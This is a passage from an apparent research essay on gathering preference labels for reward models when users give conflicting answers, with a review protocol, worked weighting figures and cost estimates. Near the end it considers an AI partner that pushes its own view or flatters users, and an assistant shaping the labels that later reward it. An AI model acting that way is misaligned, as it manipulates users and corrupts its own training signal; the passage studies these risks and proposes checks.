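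This is closer to an idealised preference than to the view from manywhere. The equation assumes that D* exists, which is doubtful if the founder still doesn't rank comfort against criticism after careful thought. Ludwig and colleagues also define reflective equilibrium by the choice reached, not by how the person reached it, so software could do much of the reflecting for her. For Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, the person must compare the different perspectives herself, and the comparison need not produce a stable choice.

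### A protocol for preference labels

The experiments suggest that when a person's answers may conflict, label collection should include asking that person to resolve the conflict. Participants should be users judging answers to their own questions, because an annotator who resolves a conflict about somebody else's business plan has settled only his own opinion.

1. The founder sees responses A and B and says which she would rather receive. Later, with other items in between, she says which would help her more in a month's time. The developer randomises the order of the questions and the sides on which the responses appear, and repeats some items exactly to measure ordinary noise.
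2. If her answers agree, the developer records A or B. If they differ, a new screen shows both responses, both questions and both of her answers, without calling either answer a mistake.
3. She can settle on A, settle on B or leave the conflict unresolved. No option is selected in advance, and each takes the same number of clicks.
4. She gives a reason. She may have misread something, changed her mind or been unable to decide, or she may think that each answer is right in its own situation.

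The last reason matters because the founder may consistently want reassurance on a Friday night and criticism before she signs a lease. If so, she would give the developer information that neither label contained.

Suppose 100 founders take part and answer as the annotators did earlier. If nobody switches from B to A, 30 people choose A both times, 20 choose B both times, and 50 see the review screen. Suppose 10 of these 50 settle on A, 25 on B, and 15 leave the conflict unresolved. The final record is 40 for A, 45 for B, and 15 unresolved.

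The A and B records can enter a Bradley-Terry reward model as ordinary labels. The unresolved ones need a decision.

| How the developer uses the answers | Weight for A | Weight for B | Gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools all 200 original answers | 110 | 90 | +0.20 |
| Uses final answers, omits unresolved | 40 | 45 | −0.12 |
| Uses final answers, splits unresolved equally | 47.5 | 52.5 | −0.10 |

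In this example the review reverses the ranking, and how unresolved answers are handled hardly matters. It would matter much more if 4 people chose A, 1 chose B and 95 couldn't settle. Omitting the 95 gives a gap of +1.39, the same as if 80 of 100 people had firmly preferred A. Splitting them evenly between A and B gives +0.06.

Splitting is safer here, but it records the responses as equally good, and an undecided founder may not mean that. If A and B were exactly equal for her, correcting one awkward sentence in A should make her prefer it. If she is torn between comfort and criticism, she would probably still be torn after the correction. A tie therefore trains the reward model to overestimate how easily a small improvement would settle her choice.

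A developer could instead leave these records out of the scores and train a second model to predict when users will leave a choice unresolved. When that seems likely, the assistant could ask the founder which kind of answer she wants. If she has said that each answer suits a different situation, the developer could keep both labels and add the situation to the reward model's input. The developer then wouldn't have to decide which score to raise, and the assistant would only need to find out which situation she is in.

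### Whether the review is one more frame

The review screen could itself favour one response. The founder may feel weak if it lists her request for comfort first, or be left thinking about how lonely she is if it lists the request last. If 60 per cent of people with conflicting answers settled on A when the screen showed their comfort answer first, but only 30 per cent did when it came last, the review would have produced its own framing effect. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment on the related question of whether making the relation between two gambles' outcomes clearer changes which choices people regard as mistakes.

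Developers can randomise the order to detect such an effect, but they can't remove every feature of the screen. Ludwig and colleagues suggest asking some people again in new settings, because a choice in reflective equilibrium should survive new framings and attempts at persuasion. They call this test imperfect, and a stubborn person would pass it without having reflected.

The objection seems decisive against anyone who claims that the final click reveals a preference free of context. It is weaker against Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, who never claim to offer a neutral standpoint. They can say that the founder now knows about two influences on her answer instead of one, and can take responsibility for that answer. But the developer still chooses which influences to show her, and so keeps some power over the result.

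### Pressure to please and to agree

People may also revise their answers because they think the developer wants consistency. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that all existing methods of confronting people with their violations involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck designed their reversed rules to measure this pressure, and the rules worked reasonably well in the laboratory. But preference labelling often happens online, and in their online experiment on the independence axiom, participants changed their choices to fit the standard rule and the reversed one equally often, at 31 per cent each.

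The same online data cast some doubt on the idea that people revise their choices because they have thought carefully. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. People with above-average scores did each about equally often. Less reflective participants may have deferred to the axiom, or they may have found it more useful when a choice was hard. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices had been the most troubling, and that switching to the choices that fit the axiom had resolved them.

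A labelling team can reduce this pressure by never stating a rule, and can measure what remains by showing the review screen to some people whose answers already agreed. If many of them also change their answers, the screen is prompting changes even where there is no conflict to resolve. Fatigue can have the opposite effect, causing people to leave conflicts in place. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in which declining a rule cost $1, people left 33 per cent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. A conflict left unresolved late in a long session may only mean that the person was tired.

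An AI partner adds a further danger because it can argue. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of students deciding whether to finish an aircraft after learning that a rival's is better and cheaper. Most would finish it if told how much had already been spent, but not otherwise. GPT-4o advised ignoring the past spending. That is sound advice because counting past spending is a recognised error, but there is no similar principle for how much the founder should value comfort. A partner that treated her wish for reassurance as another bias would press its own answer on her, while one that flattered her could make her surer of a bad decision, as in the sycophancy experiments.

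The problem is worse if the partner is the assistant being trained, since it would help produce the labels that later reward it. A developer could limit the partner to the founder's own recorded answers and reasons, and compare the results with those from a plain screen. The developer could also have the partner raise considerations for A first with some people and for B first with others. If the two groups settle on different responses, the partner is influencing what they decide.

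### What it costs to ask

In Blair and colleagues' first study, the reflective dialogue took an average of 16 minutes, while 30 ordinary labels would have taken about 8 minutes at the participants' usual pace, but the dialogue led to better predictions. In the second study, the dialogue took over 18 minutes and predicted less well than a network trained on 30 labels, which would have taken about 7 minutes to complete.

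The protocol for founders requires less work. If a label takes 30 seconds and a review takes 2 minutes, collecting two labels from each of 100 people and reviewing 50 conflicts takes 200 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for one label each. Using the protocol on 5 per cent of a dataset would raise the total labelling time by 15 per cent. That seems reasonable for questions that come up often, such as how bluntly an assistant should criticise people's work. The protocol would be a bad choice for the woman with the swollen calf, who needs an answer today and should not have to fill in a questionnaire first.

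Sampling has another drawback besides its expense. The view from manywhere gives authority to the person who has compared her own answers, but a reward model applies the results to people who haven't compared theirs. If 45 founders settle on criticism and 40 on reassurance, the next founder to use the assistant still hasn't settled on either. The labels are better evidence of what she might decide than unexamined clicks, but they don't carry her authority, so the assistant would still have to let her decide for herself.
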